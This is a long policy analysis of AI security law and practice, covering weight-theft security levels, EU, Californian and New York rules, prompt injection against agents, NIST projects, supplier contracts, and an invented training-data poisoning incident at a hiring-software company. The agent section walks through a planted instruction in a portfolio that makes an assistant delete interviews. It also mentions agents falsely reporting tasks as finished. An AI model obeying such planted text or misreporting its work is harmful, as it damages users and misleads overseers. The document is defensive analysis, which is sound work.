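The code requires signatories to report how far their measures align with relevant standards or guidance, and cites as an example a report from RAND, an American research organisation. In that report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They also defined five security levels and recommended preliminary measures for each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief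 executive co-wrote the report.

Each level assumes a stronger attacker, and the figures below are the report's rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals for several months | $1 million |
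| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level attackers | A hundred people for a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people for several years | $1 billion |

Every security goal under the EU code must include insiders and non-state outsiders among the attackers it addresses, which roughly matches SL3. However, the code doesn't require SL3, and a developer could choose a goal that covers only some of the methods these attackers use.

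The levels are useful because a company's claim that its weights are "secure" only makes sense if it specifies the attacker. A locked storage account might stop an amateur but not someone who has bribed an administrator. The levels are still estimates. Nobody can stage a billion-dollar attack to test SL5, which may be why *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for data centres, claims only that its security could "plausibly" stop such operations.

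### What developers disclose

Leading developers have published security commitments, but they use different scales. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had applied its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not against sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This is close to SL3, except that it leaves out some insiders.

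The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends about SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations don't show what level the company has reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has its own "High" security standard.

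A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, noted that developers' actual security levels weren't publicly known. The EU code may not change this much, because signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. A company has good reasons to keep its list of defences secret, but it could disclose its target level, and whether an outside reviewer agreed that it had reached that level, without helping a thief.

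### California and New York

American states have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The company must follow its framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

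SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company with modest protections could comply by describing them accurately. A theft of weights also counts as a critical safety incident, which companies must report, only if it results in death or injury. That harm may happen long after the theft or be impossible to trace to it, so a company might not have to report the theft when the warning would be most useful.

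Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

Companies can prepare one framework that covers both the EU code and SB 53. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drafted an example that marks the source of each clause. The EU code requires much more on security because it lists specific objectives, while SB 53 lets companies choose their own protections.

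### Why weights are hard to classify

Copying weights from storage is AI-specific if judged by the asset targeted, but usually conventional if judged by the weakness exploited. RAND's nine categories of attack include running unauthorised code through unpatched flaws and compromising existing credentials, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain*. Others involve bribery, extortion, physical break-ins and suppliers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* describes the methods as "some unique to AI and some not".

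The number of the code's 25 objectives that count as AI-specific therefore depends on the test. Only two address a weakness specific to AI, but 13 count if the test is whether the asset is specific to AI, because that adds the eleven familiar measures for protecting weights. A standard limited to "AI-specific vulnerabilities" would leave out those eleven measures, which a standard for "AI-specific assets" would include.

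The weakness test is still better for deciding who should do the work, because a security engineer knows more about encryption and access control than a data scientist does. But the asset affects how much protection is enough, and an engineer who treats the weights like any other large file might choose the right kind of controls but make them far too weak.

The size of the file can also help the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take about eighteen and a half days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic included such limits in its 2025 measures.

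Limiting outbound bandwidth works because a language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. It is less effective for services that send out images or video, which need more bandwidth. A thief could also get around the limit by compressing the weights or using several connections, and the limit does not prevent physical theft of a disk.

The techniques that make models better are also valuable, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to them, identifying 44 ways to steal them. An employee could reveal a useful training method in a short conversation. Companies can gather weights in a few secure places, as RAND points out, but can't do that with ideas. A developer could therefore protect its model well and still lose much of the knowledge needed to build a similar one.

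### Accelerators and very large clusters

Some conventional controls, such as encryption, need new engineering before they work on AI hardware. A company can encrypt weights on a disk or while they cross a network, but an accelerator normally has to decrypt them before using them. Someone who controls the server at that moment may be able to read the decrypted weights from memory.

Confidential computing keeps model weights in a protected area that even the server's administrator can't read. Before the weights arrive, the chip produces a signed record of the software it is running, a step known as attestation. A separate key service compares this record with an approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match, so an intruder who has changed the software shouldn't receive the key.

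Confidential computing is fairly manageable on one server. But a large training run may divide a model among thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, so the company has to protect the links between chips as well as the chips. Encryption can slow those exchanges, and every replacement machine has to pass attestation before it joins the run. The EU code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", which is reasonable while the cost and difficulty vary so much.

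Confidential computing also cannot detect harmful behaviour by an approved program. If the approved inference software has a flaw that exposes the weights, the chip will still protect that software while it leaks them.

Other routine measures also become harder at this scale. A training run regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that engineers can recover from a fault. Each checkpoint is another file that could be stolen, and the company has to add it to the register of copies. Installing a security update may mean pausing expensive work on thousands of machines, so the company needs a way to update them in groups or at a planned checkpoint.

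Researchers also need to inspect and change models. If every experiment takes a week to approve, they may copy weights to a less secure machine to get their work done. The abstract of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for data-centre standards that are both specific to AI and "productivity-optimised". Productivity matters to security because a control that staff routinely avoid doesn't provide much protection.

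Many developers rent their data centres. Article 55 of the AI Act still makes them responsible for security, but the cloud company controls the doors, the guards and often the chips' firmware. The contract between them should therefore give the developer evidence about those protections and a right to prompt notice of any breach.

### Whether the duty repeats general security law

Companies can fairly object that the EU already has cybersecurity laws. In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed the AI Act, the Code of Practice, the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 as parts of one legal framework for cybersecurity. A large cloud company that also develops models may have to explain its passwords, patches and incident plans under several of them. If most of the Code of Practice's security objectives are conventional, a separate AI duty may mainly add paperwork.

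A company can't recall stolen model weights. The thief can train the copy further to remove restrictions on dangerous uses, and the company can't monitor how the copy is used. Stronger prevention is therefore worth paying for, even if the methods are familiar.

Stolen model weights can't be recalled, but neither can stolen medical records. The harm from a stolen model is unusual because it could fall on people with no connection to the company or its customers. Nevo argues that market forces won't solve the problem alone, although companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. A company has more reason to account for its own lost sales than for the damage from a cyberattack that someone else carries out with its model.

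The reply is also weaker for older models. Once anyone can download a better model, a stolen copy adds little danger. The exemption in the code reflects this. A special duty is easiest to justify for the few models well ahead of those available to the public.

The duty in Article 55 is worth having for those models, but developers shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. Under the code, signatories can already refer to reports they have given the AI Office, and may be able to rely on international standards for the parts those standards cover. A developer whose ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers its training clusters could use it as evidence for many of the twelve general objectives. It would still need separate evidence for the other thirteen objectives, including proof that someone knows where every copy of the weights is.

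## Prompt injection and AI agents

Access controls stop people and programs from reading files without permission, but they help less when a program with valid permission follows an attacker's instructions. This can happen to an AI agent, which uses a model to plan a task and calls other software to carry it out. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that an attacker could hijack an agent inside an AI company and use it as a trusted insider to steal models and code.

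The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model instructions directly or hides them in a document or web page that the model will read. In the second form, called indirect prompt injection, the victim may be the person using the system. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a November 2025 case in which instructions hidden in a website caused Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out.

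### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Databases had a similar problem with commands that attackers typed into web forms. Developers can largely prevent it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains.

A language model has no enforced separation between instructions and data. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence, and the model applies the same learned calculation to all of it to predict what comes next. Developers can mark where each part came from and train the model to give some parts priority. But this training only makes the model tend to respect those marks, and an unusual document may still cause it to ignore them.

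A blanket ban on following instructions in documents wouldn't work. A recruiter, for example, might reasonably ask an assistant to fill in a form by following the guidance printed on it. The model has to distinguish the instructions the user wants it to follow from the others, and it can make mistakes.

### How a document can cancel an interview

Suppose a recruiter uses an assistant that can read files and manage a calendar.

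1. The recruiter connects the assistant to the calendar and grants it permission to add, move and delete events.
2. A candidate sends a portfolio containing a sentence that asks AI assistants to cancel the afternoon's other interviews.
3. The recruiter asks for a summary of the portfolio, and the application puts its text into the model's input.
4. The model writes the summary and also produces a request to delete three events.
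5. The application passes the request to the calendar with an access token, a digital pass that shows what the assistant may do.
6. The calendar server checks the token, finds that it allows deletion and removes the interviews.

By the weakness test, the attack is specific to AI because it depends on how the model responds to text. The harm, however, occurred in an ordinary calendar with no flaw to patch. The attack used a permission that the recruiter had validly granted, not a stolen password.

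### Limits outside the model

The company could have limited the damage at several points without making the model any better at recognising hostile text.

| Control | Effect on the attack | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The calendar refuses to delete events if the assistant may only read them | An assistant that schedules interviews needs to change some events |
| A separate identity for the agent | The calendar's records show that the assistant made the change, and staff can revoke its access | The first deletion still succeeds |
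| Isolation | An assistant that reads portfolios in an environment with no link to the calendar can't change it | Someone may add the link later for convenience |
| Approval | The recruiter sees the planned deletions and can refuse them | A busy recruiter may approve without reading |
| Logging | Staff can find out what happened and restore the events | Candidates may already have received cancellations |

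Least privilege is the most dependable of these controls because the service the agent connects to enforces it. Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model not to delete files is only a suggestion, so developers should remove the ability to delete from the interface it uses. In their example, an agent that summarises email needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. An agent also shouldn't have more access than the person it is working for.

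Permissions can change during a task. The assistant could lose permission to edit the calendar after opening a file from outside the company, then regain it for a new task that doesn't involve the file. Nannini and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's privileges according to how trusted its input is, and issuing credentials only for the action it is about to take.

Spain's data protection authority recommended a related rule in February 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. Under the rule, an agent without human oversight shouldn't combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking action that affects people. The recruiter's assistant does all three. The company could remove one, for example by having the assistant draft calendar changes for the recruiter to make.

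Many people share their own passwords with agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, explains that this makes it hard to establish who did what. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. It also warns against long-lived API keys, which developers often leave in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds them can use them. A short-lived token for one service would limit what a thief could do.

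Applications can easily ask for human approval too often. NIST compares constant requests for permission with attacks that send someone login notifications until they accept one. Approval is better reserved for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending rejections. The application should also show the recruiter the exact events it will delete, because a hijacked model could describe the change misleadingly.

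Logs need to come from outside the model. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. If an assistant manages a calendar, the calendar server's record is therefore better evidence of what the assistant did than its own account.

### Training and filtering

Developers can also address the cause by training a model on documents containing planted instructions and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. Or they can add a filter, often another model, that scans incoming text or checks whether a planned action fits the user's request. Both methods are useful, but they rely on recognising patterns, so some attacks will get through.

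A low failure rate can be misleading if an attacker can keep trying. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. Some attackers will repeat the same failed trick, but a skilled one will learn from each failure, so testing against a fixed list of attacks may make a defence look stronger than it is.

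Filters also block legitimate work. Suppose 5 of 5,000 job applications contain planted instructions, and a filter catches all 5 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The recruiter will get about 105 alerts, about 100 of them false. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through. Any company choosing a filter needs to know the actual figures for its own documents.

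Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis of prompt injection that found existing defences couldn't combine high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. They also cite a survey in which Kim and colleagues concluded that current defences reduce individual failures but don't stop a compromise from spreading between tools, or an agent from doing harm with its legitimate permissions.

That last finding is also a reason for caution about permissions. If the assistant's job includes cancelling interviews, it will have permission to cancel one whether the recruiter or the candidate wants it cancelled. The company could limit it to one cancellation an hour, but someone may lose a job because of a single cancellation. Restricting permissions also makes the assistant less useful, since it can't schedule anything with read-only access.

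The argument for relying mainly on limits outside the model is that their failures are easier to predict. If a calendar service is correctly set to deny an agent permission to delete events, it will refuse every deletion request the agent makes. An administrator can set the permission wrongly, but another can check the setting. This argument is based on how the controls work, not on a trial comparing them with filters on the same tasks. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* similarly recommends secondary systems around language models and, in some situations, not using the models at all. Training and filtering are still useful, particularly when the harm is in the model's answer itself, which permissions cannot prevent.

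### Which EU requirements cover prompt injection

If the assistant is part of a high-risk system, the general duty in Article 15(5) of the AI Act probably covers the cancelled interviews, because an outsider altered the system's use by exploiting a weakness in it. The planted sentence could also count as an input designed to make the model err, which the Act lists as an AI-specific threat.

*Regulating AI Agents* nevertheless argues that the list is "not well-suited to AI agents". The threats on it involve tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, but an attacker could also exploit an agent over a long period or have it combine steps that each look harmless. For example, requests to read a calendar and to send an email may each be routine, but together they could reveal who has applied for a job.

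The criticism is stronger against the guidance than against the duty itself. Because the Act's list isn't exhaustive, a provider can't ignore an attack just because it takes several steps. But the draft standard, prEN 18282, follows the same list and has only about a page on generative AI. A document with planted instructions might also come under the draft's fuller clause on data poisoning, because the draft counts tampering with retrieved data as poisoning. Some of the likely measures under that clause, such as limiting who can add data, don't suit a hiring assistant that must accept documents from strangers.

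The standard's exclusion of conventional security creates a larger problem. Working from the Act and the standard's public scope, Nannini and colleagues expected the standard to cover agents' privileges, but the enquiry draft's table of contents has no heading for them. Restricting an agent's access to a calendar is a conventional control, although the reason for doing so is specific to AI. If CEN and CENELEC leave such restrictions to other standards, a provider could follow the AI standard and miss the measure most likely to limit the damage from an injection.

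An agent may also have to meet two sets of standards. For example, a hiring agent that employers install falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, each with its own standards. Nannini and colleagues point out that nobody has published an official mapping between prEN 18282, ETSI's AI baseline and ISO/IEC 27090, so providers have to work out the overlaps themselves. ISO/IEC 27090 reached its final draft stage in March 2026 and covers prompt injection and privilege escalation through chains of tools.

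The Act places its lightest duties on deployers, although they often choose an agent's permissions. An employer that deploys the assistant, for example, decides which calendars and inboxes to connect. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that deployers of high-risk systems must take measures to use them according to the provider's instructions, but don't have to anticipate new ways of hijacking an agent. The provider's instructions should therefore specify the narrowest permissions the agent needs, which the employer then has a duty to follow. Many agents aren't high-risk, and their providers have no duty under Article 15.

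### NIST's work on agents

Besides its planned overlay for AI agents, NIST has several projects on agent security, but none of them is a complete set of requirements. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It had already asked the public for comments, due on 9 March, on topics in agent security including indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and identity management. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST also planned sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors.

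The identity project is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed applying existing identity standards to agents, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. They also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that a system can consider the source before allowing an action. In the calendar example, the system could then treat a request differently once the assistant had read the candidate's portfolio.

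Booth and colleagues asked how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit its effects afterwards. They also asked how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Their proposal, which was open for comment until 2 April, covers agents inside organisations, where administrators have more control, but not external agents from untrusted sources.

The project aims to produce a practical guide based on a working example, but by late October it had published blog posts and not the guide. The August post drew on the comments, and the second in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Separately, on 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. These help with stolen credentials but wouldn't stop an agent from misusing its own valid token.

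In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and build on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance. The document's definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an attacker directed, so the cancelled interviews wouldn't count. During an incident, staff may not know at first whether an agent followed hidden instructions or acted without any. They should preserve the documents the agent read as well as a record of its actions, because the documents may be the only way to tell.

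### Whether agents need a category of their own

Many security specialists would say that an agent is untrusted software with credentials, and that organisations already know how to handle such software. Hale (2026) takes this view in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*. NIST's August post gives it considerable support by describing credential sharing, permanent keys and excessive access as problems that have troubled identity systems for decades. Even the cancelled interviews resemble the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program into using its own.

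This view leads to good decisions in the calendar case. An administrator who assumed the assistant might do anything its token allowed would have issued a narrower one, without needing to understand language models.

Conventional access control works less well when an organisation has to decide what an agent's narrow token should contain. Developers can usually list in advance what a payroll program needs to do, but people use agents partly because they can't list every step. NIST warns that an agent may try unexpected routes to its goal, including using credentials it happens to find. An agent can also become less trustworthy during a task, when it opens a hostile document. Ordinary permissions usually don't account for this change because they depend on who is making a request, not on what the program has just read.

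The tools for finer control are incomplete too. In its reply to NIST's questions, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, described the identity and access layer as "still maturing in its use and deployment". It sees a gap between the detailed results that people and agents expect from that layer and what organisations have put in place. Many organisations therefore can't yet fully follow the advice to use existing controls, although the advice is sound.

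The larger weakness is that only some of the harm depends on the assistant's credentials. If instructions in a candidate's document lead the assistant to write an unfairly favourable summary, it has used only its permission to read the file. As with a poisoned ranking, checking for this requires testing the model itself.

Agents can follow the same rules as other software for passwords, tokens and logs, but they also need tests for prompt injection. Those tests should cover the whole chain, from the document the assistant reads to the change it makes in the calendar. An assessor who looked only at the model might fail an assistant whose permissions would have made the attack harmless. Checking only permissions might lead the assessor to pass an assistant that any applicant could steer.

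## A hiring system on a rented cloud: what its provider must do

This section follows the invented résumé company from the earlier examples through one incident. The company has 30 employees and annual revenue of €4 million, and it sells its ranking software to 60 employers, including a bank and a hospital, in several EU countries. It fine-tunes another company's general-purpose language model, training it further on its own examples, and rents all its computing from a cloud company. Employers send the résumé company their hiring results, and it retrains the model on those results every month.

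As the provider under the AI Act, the résumé company must show that the whole system meets Article 15, although it controls only part of it. The cloud company runs the buildings and machines, and only the model supplier knows how it trained the original model.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the fine-tuning usually has to use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. A 30-person company is very unlikely to use that much.

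### Hosted and installed versions

The company sells the same model in two ways. Some employers use the service through a web browser, and others install the program and model on their own servers.

| | Hosted version | Installed version |
|---|---|---|
| Who patches the inference server | The résumé company | The employer |
| Who holds the records of use | The résumé company | The employer |
| How a corrected model reaches users | The company replaces it once for everyone | Each employer installs an update |
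| Does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply? | No | Yes |
| How the company proves conventional security under Article 15 | Directly, with its own evidence | Directly, or through the CRA if it meets the conditions for deemed compliance |
| Where training takes place | The rented cluster | The rented cluster |

The hosted version is easier to secure because the company can fix one server in an afternoon, whereas fixing the installed version depends on up to 60 IT departments. But the company has less legal guidance on securing the hosted version, since neither the draft AI standard nor the CRA covers its servers.

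For the installed version, the company's instructions should specify which network connections the program needs, who should have administrator access and how quickly to install updates. An employer that ignores these instructions may breach its own duties as a deployer, but its applicants will still get unreliable rankings.

### Who is responsible for each asset

The owner in this table is whoever controls the asset day to day. The evidence column lists what the résumé company could reasonably keep in its files.

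| Asset | Owner | Main requirement | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, chips and host machines | Cloud company | Article 15(5) for the system; NIS2 for the cloud company | Certificate, audit report and contract | The résumé company can't inspect them itself |
| Cloud accounts and pipeline credentials | Résumé company | Article 15(5), first sentence | Access reviews and login records | Outside the draft AI standard and the cloud certificate |
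| Original model | Model supplier | Article 15(5) on model poisoning; Article 25(4) on help from suppliers | Supplier's documents and the company's own evaluations | A backdoor that nobody has found |
| Training records | Résumé company, with data from employers | Article 15(5) on data poisoning; data-protection law | Record of every change, and poisoning tests | False results from someone with permission to enter them |
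| Fine-tuned weights | Résumé company, and employers that hold a copy | Article 15(5), though its coverage of theft is disputed; the CRA for the installed version | Register of copies and access rules | Copies on employers' servers |
| Open-source libraries | Outside maintainers | Article 15(5); the CRA for the installed version | List of components and patch records | Maintainers have no duty to help under Article 25(4) |
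| Inference server | Résumé company if hosted, employer if installed | Article 15(5); Article 13 on instructions | Patch records or an installation guide | An employer may not follow the guide |
| Logs | Résumé company, employer and suppliers | Articles 12 and 19 | A test that staff can retrieve and match them | Records that a supplier doesn't share |

The credentials row is the most worrying. The company controls its credentials completely and could protect them cheaply, but neither the draft AI standard nor the cloud company's certificate would lead anyone to check them.

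### What a cloud certificate covers

Cloud companies usually offer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report (an accountancy firm's assessment of a service company's controls), or both. These are good evidence about things the résumé company can't examine, such as door locks, staff checks, disposal of old disks and the software that separates one customer's machines from another's.

The certificate applies only to the services and locations within its scope, for a limited period. The résumé company should check that the scope includes the accelerator machines it rents, in the region where it rents them, because a certificate for ordinary storage isn't evidence about a new training service.

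It also doesn't cover what customers do with the service. Cloud companies divide security work with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. If the résumé company rents plain virtual machines, it has to patch the operating system. If it rents a managed training service, the cloud company usually does the patching. In both cases, the résumé company is responsible for its accounts, settings, data and model. SOC 2 reports often list the controls that customers must have in place for the cloud company's own controls to work, so the résumé company should compare that list with what its staff do.

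Suppose the certificate shows that the storage service encrypts every file and admits only users with a valid credential. Someone with a stolen credential could still change the training records, and the service would have worked as designed.

The contract has to cover what the certificate doesn't. ETSI only recommends such contracts, but the résumé company should at least get prompt notice of breaches, access to login and storage records, and a promise to preserve those records during an investigation. If it can't negotiate, it can still compare cloud companies' terms before choosing one, and pay for longer log retention where it is sold.

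### What suppliers owe under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party whose systems, models, tools, services, components or processes are used in that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the list by name and made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. The requirement will apply to hiring systems from December 2027.

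Under the wording of the new fining rule, an authority could fine the résumé company for a missing agreement but might have trouble fining the cloud company that refused to sign it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, and for a small company it is whichever is lower, here €120,000. The rule covers "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A model supplier is a provider of its model, so the rule probably applies to it. A cloud company that only rents out machines doesn't clearly fit any of these roles.

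Article 25(4) also leaves unclear how much of the rented computing it covers. An inference server is a service used in the system, but a training cluster is used to make the system, and the résumé company could switch it off without affecting its rankings. Including the cluster fits the paragraph's purpose, because a provider can't show that its system resists data poisoning without information about where it trains. A careful company would cover both the server and the cluster in the same agreement.

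Schnurr suggests that suppliers could help a provider comply with Article 15 by sharing, for example, possible vulnerabilities, existing safeguards, the scope of tests, events that might worsen performance, and patches when they become available. For incidents, Schnurr also suggests sharing problems found in other customers' systems that use the same input. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, recommends that contracts also cover audit rights, model changes and help during regulatory assessments.

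For the résumé company, a workable agreement with the model supplier could require the supplier to:

- identify the exact version of the model and the tests it passed
- report any backdoor, data poisoning or serious flaw that it later finds in that version
- give notice before changing or withdrawing the model
- name someone who will answer questions during an incident, with a time limit
- keep and share relevant logs if the supplier hosts the model

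Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier "pushes" to its customers from information that a customer "pulls" by asking. The supplier has to push news of a newly found backdoor, because the résumé company wouldn't know to ask. Pulling suits questions about one strange ranking, since only the company knows what went wrong.

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Details of an unfixed vulnerability would help an attacker, and a full account of the training data may reveal trade secrets, which the Act's recitals protect. Schnurr suggests confidentiality agreements or a trusted outside body that checks sensitive material and gives the provider only its conclusion. Under the Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published, some details of a general-purpose model go only to authorities, on request, partly so that they can assess high-risk systems that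 other companies built on the model. An authority might therefore know more about the model than the company that has to prove its system is secure.

### Longer supply chains and open-source models

Many companies get a model through a cloud company's catalogue and never deal with the model's developer. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and the supplier, which could mean that the résumé company needs a separate agreement with every company further up the chain. Schnurr argues that this is often impractical and prefers a sequential approach, in which each company gets information from its own supplier and passes it on. The résumé company would then ask the cloud company, which would ask the developer.

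That would save a small company a lot of work. But, as Schnurr acknowledges, the article doesn't clearly require anyone further up the supply chain to pass information down. The résumé company should therefore get the cloud company to promise to forward the developer's security notices.

Schnurr also argues that the duty should apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, acknowledges support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft for the series, and some of its members could benefit from a narrow duty. The argument is still reasonable for a search engine that an agent consults, because the search engine's owner may not know that the agent exists. It is weaker for a supplier that sells a model to a company whose only product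 is hiring software.

The open-source exception covers third parties that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. The maintainers of a training library therefore owe the résumé company no written agreement. This is sensible, because volunteers would probably stop publishing if every user could demand documents from them. The company must instead test the library, track its vulnerabilities and install patches itself.

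General-purpose AI models don't qualify for the exception, even if anyone can download them for free. If the résumé company had fine-tuned such a model, Article 25(4) would still require an agreement with the model's developer. The developer may not know the company exists, and the company may have nobody to negotiate with. Under Schnurr's reading, the developer would usually have no duty under Article 25(4), because there is no direct contract about the hiring system. This reading solves the practical problem but leaves little purpose for the words that exclude general-purpose models from the exception.

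According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the Act lets the AI Office recommend model contract terms, which could settle some of this. Public bodies buying high-risk AI already have a template, the March 2025 version described in Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. If the hospital is public, it could use those clauses with the résumé company, but they wouldn't give that company any rights against its own suppliers.

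### Where NIS2 and DORA add duties

With 30 employees and €4 million in revenue, the résumé company is too small to fall under the NIS2 directive. If it grew to 50 employees, the directive would probably cover it as a cloud service provider and require a full programme of security measures and incident reporting.

NIS2 still affects the company through its customers. The hospital probably has to follow the directive, which requires it to manage the security of its suppliers, so it may ask the résumé company about access control, backups and incident notices.

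DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied since January 2025. It requires the bank to keep a register of its technology suppliers and to have contracts with them that cover, among other things, where they keep data, how the bank gets its data back and how the supplier helps during an incident. For services that support a critical or important function, the contract must also include rights to inspect and audit the supplier and a plan for leaving it.

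Ranking job applicants probably isn't a critical function for a bank, because the bank can keep processing payments without the software. The résumé company could point this out if the bank's standard contract demands the stricter terms. The résumé company will still have to provide information about its own suppliers, and the bank may want to know whether the cloud company also runs the bank's payment systems.

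Neither law specifically addresses whether the rankings are sound. For the company, the laws mainly mean more contract terms and more questions from the customers most able to insist on answers.

### A stolen credential and 400 false records

Suppose it is March 2028, when all these rules apply. An attacker finds a long-lived access key that an engineer left in a configuration file. A pipeline uses the key to move hiring results into the training records.

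On the night of Wednesday 1 March, the attacker uses it to change 400 of the 20,000 training records, marking people who had career breaks and did well in their jobs as failed hires. The next day, the monthly retraining starts on schedule. The model learns that a career break predicts failure, and the company releases it to both groups of customers. Women take more career breaks than men, so the new rankings disadvantage many of them.

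The infrastructure team gets an alert about a login from an unfamiliar address. It cancels the key and checks for malicious software and large downloads. It finds neither, concludes that an intruder got in briefly and took nothing, and closes the case. The pipeline changes records every night, so 400 more changes don't stand out.

The model team tests the new version before release. The false records make up 2% of the data. If 2% of the test cases had the same profile and the model got them all wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only two percentage points, which is within the month-to-month variation the team allows. A week later, a recruiter at the hospital complains that experienced nurses have dropped down the list. The model team suspects a change in the job market and retrains the model on the same records, so the problem comes back.

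Each team followed a reasonable procedure but missed half of the attack. The infrastructure team knows that someone used a stolen key but not what the model learned. The model team can see an odd pattern in the rankings but has no reason to suspect a break-in. More effort by either team alone might not have helped much.

The company could have connected the two halves by logging which account changed each training record and when, and linking that log to the version of the data used to train each model. The infrastructure team could then have looked up every record changed with the stolen key, and the model team could have found every model trained on those records. It would also have helped to have a rule that any unexplained access to training data pauses the next training run until someone from each team has reviewed the access.

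On Monday 13 March, an engineer mentions the cancelled key at a meeting, and the teams finally share what they know. By ten o'clock, they are reasonably sure what happened.

### Which reports the company owes

The table below sets out the main reporting duties. A single event can trigger several of them, with different recipients and clocks.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadlines | In this case |
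|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | An actively exploited vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Early warning in 24 hours and full notification in 72; final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or one month for an incident | Probably yes for the installed version; no for the hosted one |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, including a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Up to 15 days, or 2 days in some cases | Probably, if the rankings were discriminatory |
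| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours for the organisation responsible for the data; its processors must tell it without undue delay | Probably yes |
| NIS2 | A significant incident at an organisation that the directive covers | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | Not for the résumé company; possibly for a customer |
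| DORA | A major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major and within 24 hours of learning of it; then 72 hours and one month for later reports | Unlikely, but the bank has to assess it |

The CRA duties have applied since 11 September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reported. A stolen key isn't a flaw in the installed program, so the first trigger probably doesn't apply. The second can cover an attack on a manufacturer's development process that increases the risk to users. Releasing a poisoned model to employers fits that description, even though the training cluster is probably outside the product. The company would have to send an early warning by ten o'clock on Tuesday 14 March and a full notification by the same time on Thursday.

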